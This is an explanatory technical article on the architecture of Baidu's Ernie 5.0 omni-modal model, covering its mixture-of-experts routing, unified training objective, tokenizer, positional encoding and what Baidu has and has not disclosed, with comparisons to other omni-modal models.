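# The architecture of Baidu's Ernie 5.0, one model for text, images, audio and video

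## What Ernie 5.0 is and what Baidu has disclosed about it

Ernie 5.0 is a large AI model from the Chinese search company Baidu. It can take in and produce text, images, audio and video, which Baidu calls being omni-modal. The model is called Wenxin 5.0 in Chinese, and it powers Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Developers of AI systems that handle pictures or sound usually start with a language model and attach separately trained parts for seeing, hearing or drawing, an approach called late fusion. Baidu instead trained one network on all four media from the beginning. In China Daily (2026), Baidu vice-president Wu Tian presented this as a departure from what most of the industry does.

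Baidu unveiled a preview of Ernie 5.0 on 13 November 2025 at Baidu World, its yearly showcase, and opened it to the public through Ernie Bot and to businesses through Qianfan, its cloud platform for AI models (Baidu, 2025). In its press release, Baidu praised the model's abilities but did not give its size. General release followed on 22 January 2026, as Zheng (2026) reported in *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot*. At that point, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*, Baidu had published no technical report or detailed documentation. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), by Baidu's ERNIE Team, is dated 4 February and is the source of nearly everything now known about how the model works.

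The name Ernie 5.0 covers more than one version, so a score for one may not apply to the others. In November, VentureBeat described Preview 1022, a variant Baidu had tuned for text. The version on a public leaderboard in January was labeled Ernie-5.0-0110.

### The basic machinery

A neural network computes with numbers, so text, pixels and sound waves first have to become numbers. To do this, the tokenizer cuts the raw input into tokens, the units of the sequence that the model processes. A token can be a short word or part of a long one, a patch of an image, or a short slice of sound. Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of that list inside the model is the hidden size, and a larger hidden size gives the model more room to store the information it has computed about each token.

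The network that processes these vectors is a Transformer, the design behind practically all large language models. It is a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward network. In attention, each token's vector takes in information from other tokens' vectors, taking more from those that match it better. In a question about a photograph, for example, the token for "car" can draw on the patches that show the car. The feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, or weights.

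Ernie 5.0 is autoregressive: it produces output step by step, and each step depends on what came before. For a text of n tokens, an autoregressive model breaks the probability of the whole into a chain of smaller predictions:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next in the training data. To generate something new, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Ernie 5.0 predicts text one token at a time, but predicts images and sound in larger groups of tokens.

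In an ordinary Transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so a model twice as large costs about twice as much to run. A mixture of experts (MoE) loosens that link. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a small network called the router. For each token the router scores all the experts, keeps the k best (engineers speak of "top-k") and ignores the rest. The layer's output for a token with vector x is then a weighted sum over the experts that the router kept:

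y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router assigns to it. In Ernie 5.0, tokens from every medium share one pool of experts.

An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Total parameters are all those stored, and they determine how much memory the model needs. Activated parameters are those that process one token, and they largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires. The router chooses which parameters to activate separately for each token, so a query of a few thousand tokens can use a far larger share of the model than a single token does. Press accounts sometimes report the per-token share as if it applied to a whole query. The Decoder, for instance, wrote that under 3 percent of Ernie 5.0's parameters are active "for any given query".

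Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens across an enormous body of material. According to the ERNIE Team, the material for Ernie 5.0 was web pages, books, scientific papers and code, together with images, video and audio paired or interleaved with text. The resulting base model can continue almost any sequence but has had little training in following instructions, which post-training provides. Baidu first fine-tuned the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens the ones that an automatic checking system rewards. China Daily reported that 835 specialists, from fields such as finance, healthcare, physics and history, also gave guidance on knowledge, evaluation and professional accuracy.

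### How large it is, and who said so

Baidu announced around the January release that Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, the best-known figure about the model. Both Zheng and China Daily attribute the number to the company. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* is less precise in its main chapters, where it describes a "trillion-parameter" model, which could mean 1.2 trillion as well as 2.4 trillion.

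The share of parameters in use is better supported because it appears in both places. At the release, Wu Tian said the ratio of activated parameters was below 3 percent, and the ERNIE Team writes of "an activation rate below 3%". Wu's wording is more useful because it specifies that the ratio counts parameters. An "activation rate" could also mean the share of experts that the router picks, which can be much smaller than the share of parameters because attention and some other parts of the network process every token regardless of the router.

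The share of parameters a model activates can be more than double the share of experts its router picks. Baidu states on its page for *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), a later and smaller language model with open weights, that the router picks 10 of 512 experts, or about 2 percent. The model activates 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters, or 5 percent.

Taking Wu's ratio together with the announced total gives a ceiling for the activated parameters:

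0.03 × 2.4 trillion = 72 billion

The true figure is below that, but Baidu has not said how far below. Either 40 billion or 70 billion would fit its statement. It also hasn't said whether the 2.4 trillion includes the tokenizers and the other components around the main network.

Even though the figure is only an upper limit, it shows why Baidu chose this design. An ordinary Transformer with 2.4 trillion parameters would use all of them for each token, at least 33 times as many as Ernie 5.0 uses. Ernie 5.0 must still keep all its parameters in memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.4 terabytes, the entire memory of thirty accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes each.

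The ERNIE Team says that, to its knowledge, Ernie 5.0 is the first trillion-parameter model in production that both understands and generates several media within one autoregressive network. The team limits this claim to "publicly disclosed models". The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it* pointed out at the time that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not shared parameter counts for their recent closed models. One of them may therefore have built something similar earlier without outsiders being able to tell.

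### What Baidu left out

In the technical report, the ERNIE Team gives learning rates, batch sizes, the formulas behind its reinforcement learning and the probabilities with which it trained smaller versions of the model during the same run. The chapters on architecture and training do not give the basic dimensions of the network, such as the number of layers, the hidden size, the number of experts or the value of top-k. They also leave out the number of training tokens, the number and type of chips, and the cost.

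Baidu does publish such figures for other models. The table compares what Baidu has disclosed about Ernie 5.0 with what it put on a single web page for Ernie 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026.

| | Ernie 5.0 | Ernie 5.5 Flash Base |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 280 billion |
| Activated parameters per token | under 3%, so below 72 billion | 14 billion |
| Layers | not disclosed | 43 |
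| Hidden size | not disclosed | 4,096 |
| Experts per MoE layer | not disclosed | 512, plus 1 that every token uses |
| Top-k | not disclosed | 10 |
| Pre-training tokens | "trillions" | 33.5 trillion |

The most likely reason for the difference is that Flash Base is open. Anyone who downloads its weights can read the model's dimensions from the files, so withholding the dimensions would achieve little.

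Baidu has not disclosed the number of experts or how many the router picks for each token (the top-k). Readers therefore cannot tell whether Ernie 5.0 has a few hundred experts per layer or several thousand, and cannot properly compare its routing with that of other models. If the experts are all the same size, the router must pick fewer than 3 in every 100, because the 3 percent of parameters that are active also includes the parts of the model that process every token.

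The ERNIE Team describes the training data only as "trillions of text tokens and multimodal instances", which is too vague for a good estimate of how much computation the training took. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per activated parameter per token, so with 72 billion activated parameters, each trillion tokens would need about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Five trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and thirty trillion about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and both figures could be too high because 72 billion is an upper limit. The team also states that each update of the weights used up to 56 million tokens, but not how many updates there were, so the total number of tokens can't be calculated from the batch size.

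Baidu has also disclosed only part of the hardware setup. The team explains how it divided the model among GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, but not how many copies of that arrangement ran in parallel or which chips it used. One of its memory-saving techniques relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which suggests that at least part of the work ran on Nvidia processors. Without the number of chips or the length of the training run, any estimate of the cost would be a guess.

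### Whether the weights are still closed

Baidu did not release the weights in January. The Decoder noted that this was a change from earlier Ernie models, and The Stack reported that the company was keeping the model closed. Baidu has since become much more open.

ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that Baidu open-sourced Ernie 4.5 and then, in November 2026, Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". Ernie 5.0 does not appear in that sequence. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Baidu released the weights of another 5.5 model later that month, on 24 November.

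Baidu's account on Hugging Face, a website where developers commonly publish models, also suggests that the company had not released Ernie 5.0's weights. In early November 2026, the page for Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection showed that the account had five collections, which were for Ernie 5.5 Flash, Ernie 4.5, Unlimited-OCR, ERNIE-Image and Qianfan-VL, with none for Ernie 5.0. This evidence is indirect, since a company can publish a model without placing it in a collection. Still, a release of 2.4 trillion parameters would have been hard to miss, and the weights were very probably still closed in late November 2026.

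Customers can judge Ernie 5.0's answers and time its responses, but they cannot count its parameters, see which experts a token passes through, or remove a component to measure its effect. The only evidence on those points is what the ERNIE Team chose to publish.

### From input to output

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks a question about it aloud. One set of components turns the photograph into visual tokens, and another turns the speech into audio tokens. The system combines these with any text in a single sequence, which enters the backbone, the large Transformer that all media share and that contains the pool of experts. Layer by layer, attention carries information between the tokens, so the model can relate the spoken question to the relevant part of the picture, while the router sends each token to a few experts.

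The backbone again outputs vectors, and small final components called output heads convert each vector into probabilities for the possible next tokens. Each text token corresponds to a fixed string of characters, so text needs little further processing. For a picture or video, the backbone predicts visual tokens for a low-resolution version, a decoder converts them into pixels, and a model that Baidu trained separately from the backbone adds fine detail at higher resolution. For speech and other sound, extra heads in the upper layers predict audio tokens, and an audio decoder turns them into a waveform.

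## One training objective for text, images, video and sound

Ernie 5.0's backbone learns from text, pictures and sound through a single task, which Baidu calls next-group-of-tokens prediction. It works like next-token prediction in an ordinary language model, except that the model can predict several tokens in one step, and the number depends on the medium.

### What counts as a group

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes the task in words. A formula that fits the description appears in *Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation* (2026), a paper on language models that can produce tokens in flexible orders. Divide a sequence x into m groups, g₁ to gₘ, and write its probability as a product over the groups:

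p(x) = p(g₁) · p(g₂ | g₁) · … · p(gₘ | g₁, …, gₘ₋₁)

Raising this probability means lowering the loss, −log p(x), which is the sum of the groups' losses. When each group holds one token, as it does for text in Ernie 5.0, the formula becomes the ordinary text chain.

For an image, a group is the set of all tokens at one resolution. The model predicts a very coarse version first and then finer ones, and it predicts all the tokens of one resolution in parallel:

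p(gₖ | earlier groups) = Π p(xᵢ | earlier groups)

This saves many steps. Suppose an image has grids of 1×1, 2×2, 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 tokens (Baidu does not give the real sizes). The model can then produce all 341 tokens in five steps. However, neighboring tokens in one grid cannot depend on each other's final values, so the coarser grids have to determine whatever must be consistent between them. For video, the model also works forward in time, using earlier frames as context for later ones.

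For sound, a group is the set of codes that describe one time step. Here the model predicts the codes one after another, from coarse to fine, so each code does depend on those before it in the same group:

p(gₖ | earlier groups) = Π p(cⱼ | c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁, earlier groups)

"One objective" therefore describes the product over groups accurately but slightly overstates the uniformity within them, where pictures and sound follow different rules. For every medium, the model chooses among discrete options, and training scores each choice by its log probability.

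Many image generators instead use diffusion, in which a model learns to turn noise into a picture through small corrections to continuous values, and training penalizes the squared error of each correction. The ERNIE Team kept diffusion out of the backbone, and trained its high-resolution refiner separately, to avoid "optimization conflicts" between the two kinds of loss. Such conflicts are not inevitable. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained single models from scratch with next-token prediction for text and a diffusion loss for images. With each of several image representations, their models predicted text about as well as a text-only model did. Baidu may have had good reasons for a fully discrete backbone at its scale, but it did not publish a comparison with a mixed one.

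### Looking further ahead in text

Text gets one addition, multi-token prediction. While the main output head predicts the next token, an extra module predicts a token further ahead, and training adds the extra module's loss to the main one:

L = L(next token) + λ · L(further token)

The ERNIE Team set the weight λ to 0.3 in the first stage of pre-training and lowered it to 0.1 when it moved to longer sequences. The extra loss pushes the backbone to compute information that will be useful beyond the next token. The module can also speed up generation. The full model checks the module's prediction in its next pass, and if it matches the model's own, that pass yields two tokens in roughly the time usually needed for one.

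The full model still determines each text token based on all the tokens before it, so despite the name, this does not turn text into larger groups. The team says the method improves output and speeds up inference, but does not specify how many tokens ahead the module predicts or how much faster inference becomes.

### The text tokenizer

Baidu retrained its text tokenizer for Ernie 5.0, mainly to handle many languages better. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. If a character is too rare to have its own token, the tokenizer represents it as raw bytes.

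The number of bytes in a character depends on the encoding. Most tokenizers use UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. The ERNIE Team chose UTF-16BE, which uses two bytes for either. The character 中 is E4 B8 AD in UTF-8 and 4E 2D in UTF-16BE. A rare Chinese character thus needs at most two tokens instead of three. English letters double in length, but the extra byte is always zero, so the first rounds of merging should combine it with the letter.

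The team also used BPE dropout, in which the tokenizer randomly skips some merges during training, so the model sees the same word split in different ways and relies less on the most frequent patterns. BPE normally stops merging at a space, so in languages that put no spaces between words, such as Chinese, it can fuse a whole phrase into one token. For example, 人工智能技术 ("artificial intelligence technology") could become a single token, although it consists of two ordinary words. Such tokens take up space in the vocabulary and appear too rarely for the model to learn them well. The team therefore filtered out long phrases that standard word-segmentation software can split.

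These are sensible choices for a company whose users mostly write Chinese. Baidu gives no vocabulary size and no comparison with its previous tokenizer, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Bringing the losses to one scale

If the losses from different media were simply added up, their balance would depend on how each medium is encoded. Guessing at random among 100,000 text tokens gives a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, per token, while guessing one of the bits in which Ernie 5.0's visual tokenizer stores images gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Images also contribute far more tokens than their captions do.

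Developers correct for this with weights:

L = w(text) · L(text) + w(vision) · L(vision) + w(audio) · L(audio)

The ERNIE Team reports using a "posterior-based" weighting that rescales the losses of the different media to the same interval, and says this makes training more stable. The team gives no formula, but the term suggests that the weights are calculated from losses measured during training, so they would not have to be set by hand.

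Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, set the loss weights by hand for its own omni-modal model. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives weights of 1.75 for plain text, 1.5 for text that accompanies speech, 0.25 for audio, and 0.1 for an additional term on the audio token that carries meaning. Vision was added later at 0.25. The team chose the speech-stage weights after extensive trials, as the best balance between keeping text ability and improving audio. This is direct evidence that the media compete, at least during training, and that someone has to decide how much each one counts.

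Baidu's method also makes that decision, using a rule. The rule is slightly at odds with the team's statement that the shared objective "avoids explicit modality boundaries", because the loss weighting depends on which medium a token comes from, even though the router doesn't require that information.

### Giving every token a position

Attention by itself ignores order. It compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, and the result would be the same if the words were shuffled. Most current models fix this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the numbers in each vector as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions m and n, a pair that rotates by θ per position contributes

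|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the match score, where φ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. Only the distance m − n matters, so the model can learn patterns such as "the word just before" that hold anywhere in a text.

A single position number works for text but loses the layout of an image, where a patch has neighbors above and below as well as to the sides. The ERNIE Team's scheme, Uni-RoPE, gives every token three coordinates: t for time, h for height and w for width. Text and audio tokens use the same value for all three, which makes the scheme equivalent to ordinary RoPE for those tokens. For visual tokens, t is the frame number, and h and w give the position within that frame. Coarse and fine versions of an image share a center, so a coarse token lies in the middle of the finer tokens that cover the same area.

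The example sequence is the text "Draw a car", then an image with only two resolutions (1×1 and 2×2), then the text "Done." The table leaves out any markers that open and close the image. It numbers positions from 0, which is an assumption.

| Token | Group | (t, h, w) | What Baidu's description leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | the starting value |
| a | 2 | (1, 1, 1) | |
| car | 3 | (2, 2, 2) | |
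| image, 1×1 | 4 | (3, 3.5, 3.5) | whether the image continues from 3 or restarts at 0; whether fractions occur |
| image, 2×2, top left | 5 | (3, 3, 3) | whether the image continues from 3 or restarts at 0 |
| image, 2×2, top right | 5 | (3, 3, 4) | same |
| image, 2×2, bottom left | 5 | (3, 4, 3) | same |
| image, 2×2, bottom right | 5 | (3, 4, 4) | same |
| Done | 6 | (5, 5, 5) or (8, 8, 8) | how the count resumes after an image |
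| . | 7 | (6, 6, 6) or (9, 9, 9) | same |

The ten tokens form seven groups. The coordinate 3.5 is midway between 3 and 4, so the single coarse token is at the center of the four fine ones.

The two options for "Done" come from two ways of counting. The ERNIE Team writes that the value for text "follows token index in the sequence", and "Done" is the ninth token, number 8 when counting from 0. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team instead starts each new medium one above the highest coordinate so far, which here gives 5. The gap is much larger in practice. After an image of 32×32 tokens, Qwen's rule moves the count forward by 32, whereas counting every token moves it forward by at least 1,024 and would use up the range of positions that the model saw in training much faster.

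Qwen's scheme also ties positions to time. One step of t is 80 milliseconds in both audio and video, so a spoken word and the frame that shows it get matching values. Baidu describes frame numbers for video and sequence numbers for audio but doesn't mention a shared clock. If there is none, Ernie 5.0 has to learn from the data which sound belongs to which frame.

### How other systems combine the media

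Qwen3-Omni is a clear case of late fusion. The Qwen Team started with its finished language model, Qwen3, and attached a vision encoder of about 540 million parameters and an audio encoder of about 650 million, which it had trained on 20 million hours of sound. It first trained only the encoders, keeping the language model frozen, and then trained all the parts together on about 2 trillion tokens, including 0.57 trillion of text, 0.77 trillion of audio and 0.82 trillion of images. The combined model, called the Thinker, generates text. A smaller Transformer, the Talker, produces speech from the Thinker's internal representations of sound and images, but neither model can produce pictures.

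The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) now describes the team's approach as "native omnimodal training", but the successor keeps this division. LongCat-Flash-Omni is an even clearer example of how loosely the field uses such labels. Meituan's team calls its method early fusion, yet it first trained the language model on about 16 trillion tokens of text alone, roughly two thirds of all the pre-training tokens it reports. It then added speech, images and video, in that order. The vision encoder had already been trained separately on 14.6 billion samples. The model does resemble Ernie 5.0 in that its backbone predicts audio tokens directly, without a separate Talker, but it cannot generate images.

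Fewer developers start with all media at once. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Emu3.5, a 2025 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as an example for text and vision. More models that both interpret and generate images appeared in the spring of 2026. A survey, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), lists SenseNova-U1; Tuna-2, which replaces the vision encoder with direct pixel embeddings; and LLaDA2.0-Uni, which builds on a diffusion language model instead of an autoregressive one.

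Ernie 5.0 goes further than Qwen3-Omni and LongCat-Flash-Omni because its backbone is trained on every medium from the first step and the model generates every medium. However, "from scratch" applies only to the backbone. Baidu trained the visual tokenizers beforehand, and it trained the audio tokenizer to imitate Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Some of the model's knowledge of pictures and speech therefore came from separately trained parts, as in late fusion.

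### Does training from scratch prevent an "ability seesaw"?

Improving a model in one medium can make it worse in another. The ERNIE Team calls this the "ability seesaw", attributes it to late fusion, and writes that training a model on all media together from scratch reduces it.

To test that claim, Baidu would have needed to train at least two more models of the same size. A text-only model trained on the same text would show whether including the other media makes the model worse at text, and a late-fusion model trained on the same data would show whether attaching them later does more harm. The technical report contains neither. It compares the finished Ernie 5.0 with other developers' models, which differ from it in size, data and post-training. Its ablations, experiments that change one part of a model to measure the effect, deal with routing and elastic training. Controls at 2.4 trillion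 parameters would have been extremely expensive, but small ones are affordable, and other groups have run them.

In the broadest study, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, mostly with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, that take in images and text and produce text. Some had a separate vision encoder, and others fed image patches straight into the Transformer. Neither design had a clear overall advantage. When both were trained from scratch, their loss fell at almost the same rate with computing power C, in proportion to C^−0.0494 with the encoder and C^−0.0492 without it. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small budgets and needed fewer parameters.

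Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from a language model that had already seen more than 2 trillion tokens. On image captions, the model trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens. On plain text and on documents that mix text and images, it could need up to a trillion. Training from scratch is therefore attractive to a company that would otherwise have to pay for the language model first, but less so to one that already owns a good one. Since both routes lead to about the same performance, the experiment provides little evidence about a seesaw.

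The strongest evidence against Baidu's claim comes from a late-fusion model. The Qwen Team trained a text-only, a vision-language and an omni-modal model, each with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, using identical text and image data where they overlapped. On 13 text benchmarks, the omni-modal base model beat the text-only one on seven, tied on one and lost on five by less than a point each. It also beat the vision-language model on nine of twelve tests. The team attributes these results to mixing the media early in pre-training, which is close to Baidu's own reasoning. But the omni-modal model used separately trained encoders, so late fusion does not have to improve one medium at the expense of another.

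After post-training, however, Qwen3-Omni scores below its text-only counterpart on 10 of 11 text tests. It scores 76.0 against 90.0 on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and 81.0 against 84.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It scores higher only on AIME25, a mathematics competition. The cause of the gap is uncertain, because post-training may have differed between the two models in more than the media involved. Still, equal base models evidently do not guarantee equal finished models, and Ernie 5.0 has no published text-only counterpart to compare it with.

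Two studies from 2026 measured how adding other media affects a model trained from scratch. In one, Wu and colleagues, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained models with up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and between zero and 75 billion tokens of images with text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. But matching the text loss of a text-only model took an estimated 4.7 percent more total computing when the multimodal tokens equaled 10 percent of the text tokens, and 16.9 percent more when they equaled 30 percent. Both increases are smaller than the proportion of data added, which means that training on the images reduced the computing needed for text. The larger models also improved on text-only puzzles about mazes and maps.

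Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. On ordinary web text, adding raw video did not harm text prediction and may have helped slightly, but adding captioned images made it worse. The researchers suspect the captions, whose language differs from that of normal web pages. On a collection of text further from the training data, every model trained on mixed data did somewhat worse than the text-only model. If the researchers are right about captions, the trade-off between text and other abilities could depend more on how a developer writes and selects captions than on whether it trains the model from scratch. Baidu's training data includes captioned images, video and audio, but the company has not disclosed the proportions.

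These experiments all used models much smaller than Ernie 5.0, which may activate up to 72 billion parameters per token. Most also leave out the hardest part, image generation. *More Than Seeing* (2026) points out that Shukor and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compute the loss on text tokens only, so their models never learn to produce an image. Tong and colleagues did train image generation, but with diffusion and without sound. The experiments make it plausible that Baidu's model gives up little text ability for its other skills, but it remains unproven that training from scratch is the reason or that late fusion would have done worse.

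### Is it the first of its kind?

The ERNIE Team's claim to be first carries conditions, such as having a trillion parameters and generating several media within one autoregressive network, that rule out the nearest rivals. LongCat-Flash-Omni came out earlier but has 560 billion parameters and produces no images. Qwen3-Omni is far smaller and uses a separate network for speech. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in the same month as Ernie 5.0, has about a trillion parameters and accepts images, but it outputs only text, and Wu and colleagues classify it as a late-fusion model.

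Only new information about an older model could overturn Baidu's claim to be first. The most likely candidates are OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5, which the LongCat Team credits with handling text, audio, images and video within a single model. Baidu's wording excludes both because OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the models' sizes. The claim holds against the other rivals named here.

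## One pool of experts for every medium

Ernie 5.0 puts all its experts into one pool, and training determines which experts process each token. Baidu's previous model, Ernie 4.5, reserved some experts for text and others for pictures. Baidu could have done the same in Ernie 5.0, because a shared training objective doesn't determine which parameters each medium uses.

### Inside one layer

For a token with vector x, the router computes the score of expert i from a vector wᵢ that it stores for that expert:

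sᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x)

The dot product wᵢ · x is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, used the sigmoid for language models at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had found that it worked better than softmax, which makes all the experts' scores add up to 1. The ERNIE Team adopted their method of balancing the experts, but does not specify in its description of the architecture how Ernie 5.0's router turns dot products into scores.

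The scores of the k experts that the router keeps also serve as their weights, and the layer adds the weighted outputs to the token's vector:

h = x + Σ sᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Because x itself stays in the sum, the experts compute a correction to the vector and do not have to rebuild it.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token might score 0.80 for expert A, 0.60 for B, 0.58 for C and 0.30 for D. The router keeps A and B, so the result is x + 0.80 · E_A(x) + 0.60 · E_B(x). Expert C contributes nothing, although it scored only 0.02 less than B. Near ties like this make routing sensitive to tiny numerical differences, which causes problems in reinforcement learning.

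The medium of the token appears nowhere in these formulas, and that is all "modality-agnostic" means. The router can still pick up the medium from the vector. Suppose that all image tokens have a component m in common, so that x = m + z, where z differs from token to token. Then

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · m + wᵢ · z

The term wᵢ · m is the same for every image token, so it works as a fixed bonus or penalty that expert i gets for images. Training can make the bonus large enough that the expert receives mostly image tokens, or the penalty large enough that it receives hardly any. A shared pool can therefore act like separate pools for each medium, or divide its experts only partly by medium. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds a good arrangement.

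### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without some correction, a router can keep selecting the same few experts, leaving the others with too little training to become useful. Wang and colleagues call this routing collapse. Uneven loads also waste hardware. Developers spread a large model's experts over many chips, and the less busy chips sit idle until the busiest one finishes its part of the layer.

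The older remedy is an extra term in the training loss, an auxiliary loss:

L(balance) = α · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the load of expert i relative to its fair share, Pᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the term. To lower this loss, training has to lower the scores of busy experts. This changes the same parameters that the model is training to predict tokens, but for a reason unrelated to predicting them well. When Wang and colleagues tried different strengths, a small α left the loads badly uneven and a large one made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

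Their own method leaves the loss alone. It gives each expert a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router picks the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but still uses the plain score sᵢ to weight their outputs. After every training batch, the software counts how many tokens each expert received and adjusts the bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The sign is +1 for an expert with too few tokens and −1 for one with too many, so the bias moves by the same small amount u however large the imbalance is. Wang and colleagues also tried steps proportional to the imbalance, which made the loads slightly more even but did not improve the model.

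Suppose a batch in the four-expert example has 1,000 tokens. With two experts per token, there are 2,000 assignments, so each expert's fair share is 500. The table shows the same token over 101 updates at u = 0.0001, assuming that its scores do not change and that each expert's load stays on the same side of 500.

| Expert | Score | Load | Bias after 101 updates | Score plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
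| A | 0.80 | 800 | −0.0101 | 0.7899 |
| B | 0.60 | 600 | −0.0101 | 0.5899 |
| C | 0.58 | 400 | +0.0101 | 0.5901 |
| D | 0.30 | 200 | +0.0101 | 0.3101 |

Expert C now ranks above B, so the token goes to C instead. Its new result is x + 0.80 · E_A(x) + 0.58 · E_C(x), where C's weight is its original score of 0.58. A token that scored 0.90 for B and 0.20 for C would have stayed with B. The tokens that the method moves away from busy experts are therefore mainly those for which another expert is nearly as good.

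*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) analyzes the procedure as a primal-dual method for an assignment problem, a standard optimization problem. When an expert is in high demand, its bias changes to make it less likely to be chosen, until enough tokens go to other experts.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert carried on average 72 percent more than its fair share in the smaller model and 52 percent more in the larger one. With the biases, the excess was 4 percent in both. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell by less than 1 percent, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one, so the main argument for the method is that it evens out the loads.

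Baidu adjusts the biases far more slowly than the method's inventors did. Wang and colleagues got the best results with u = 0.001. At 0.0001 the loads evened out too slowly early in training, and at 0.01 the biases fluctuated later. The ERNIE Team set u to 0.0001 for the first stage of pre-training and to 0.00001 for the later stages, which used longer sequences. At the lower speed, the token in the example would need 1,001 updates to change experts.

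The team chose the lower speed to suppress oscillations from one update to the next, which it had observed in large-scale training. This reason is plausible, because if many tokens are close to a tie between experts, one step of the bias can move many of them to another expert and the next step can move them back. Wang and colleagues had tuned the speed only on their smallest model, which is no guide to one with trillions of parameters. But Baidu did not publish a comparison of different speeds, so other developers cannot tell how much the choice matters.

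The bias evens out the load over all tokens together, so experts can still specialize in one medium. Suppose half the tokens are text and half are images, with experts A and B splitting the text equally and C and D splitting the images equally. Each expert then carries a quarter of the load, and the biases don't change.

Whoever chooses the mixture of training data still influences how the experts are divided among the media, although Baidu presents the shared pool as a way to avoid dividing them by hand. If every expert specialized completely and the loads were perfectly even, a medium that supplied a fifth of the tokens would end up with a fifth of the experts.

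### What Baidu did before

Baidu released Ernie 4.5 with open weights in mid-2025, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). The largest version has 424 billion parameters and activates 47 billion per token. Its Hugging Face page, Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, lists 64 text experts and 64 vision experts, with 8 of each active. Text tokens go to text experts and visual tokens to vision experts, which Baidu calls modality-isolated routing. A smaller version with 28 billion parameters has the same two groups of 64, with 6 active in each, plus 2 shared experts, according to Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Base-PT* (2025).

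Baidu made this separation so that it could train on text and images "without one modality hindering the learning of another". It also added two loss terms, one for the router and one to balance text and image tokens.

Separate experts also suited the way Baidu trained that model. In the first two stages, it trained only the parameters for text. In the last stage, it added the vision experts, along with an image encoder and an adapter that fits the encoder's output to the language model. A developer who works in this order already has good text experts when image training begins, and has good reason to protect them. Ernie 5.0 has no previously trained text experts to protect, because its backbone trains on all media from the first step.

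The ERNIE Team gives three reasons for the change. Shared experts should let knowledge from one medium help with another. They should also specialize on their own, which the team says improves performance in each medium. Finally, nobody has to decide in advance how many experts each medium gets, which becomes difficult with more than two media.

The third reason, and the easiest to accept, is that a shared pool avoids having to decide how many experts each medium should get. Ernie 4.5 had as many experts for images as for text, but there is no reason why an even split should be right. With separate experts, Ernie 5.0 would have needed a split between text, images, video and sound, and perhaps another between understanding and generating them. Any experts set aside for sound would also sit idle whenever a customer sends only text.

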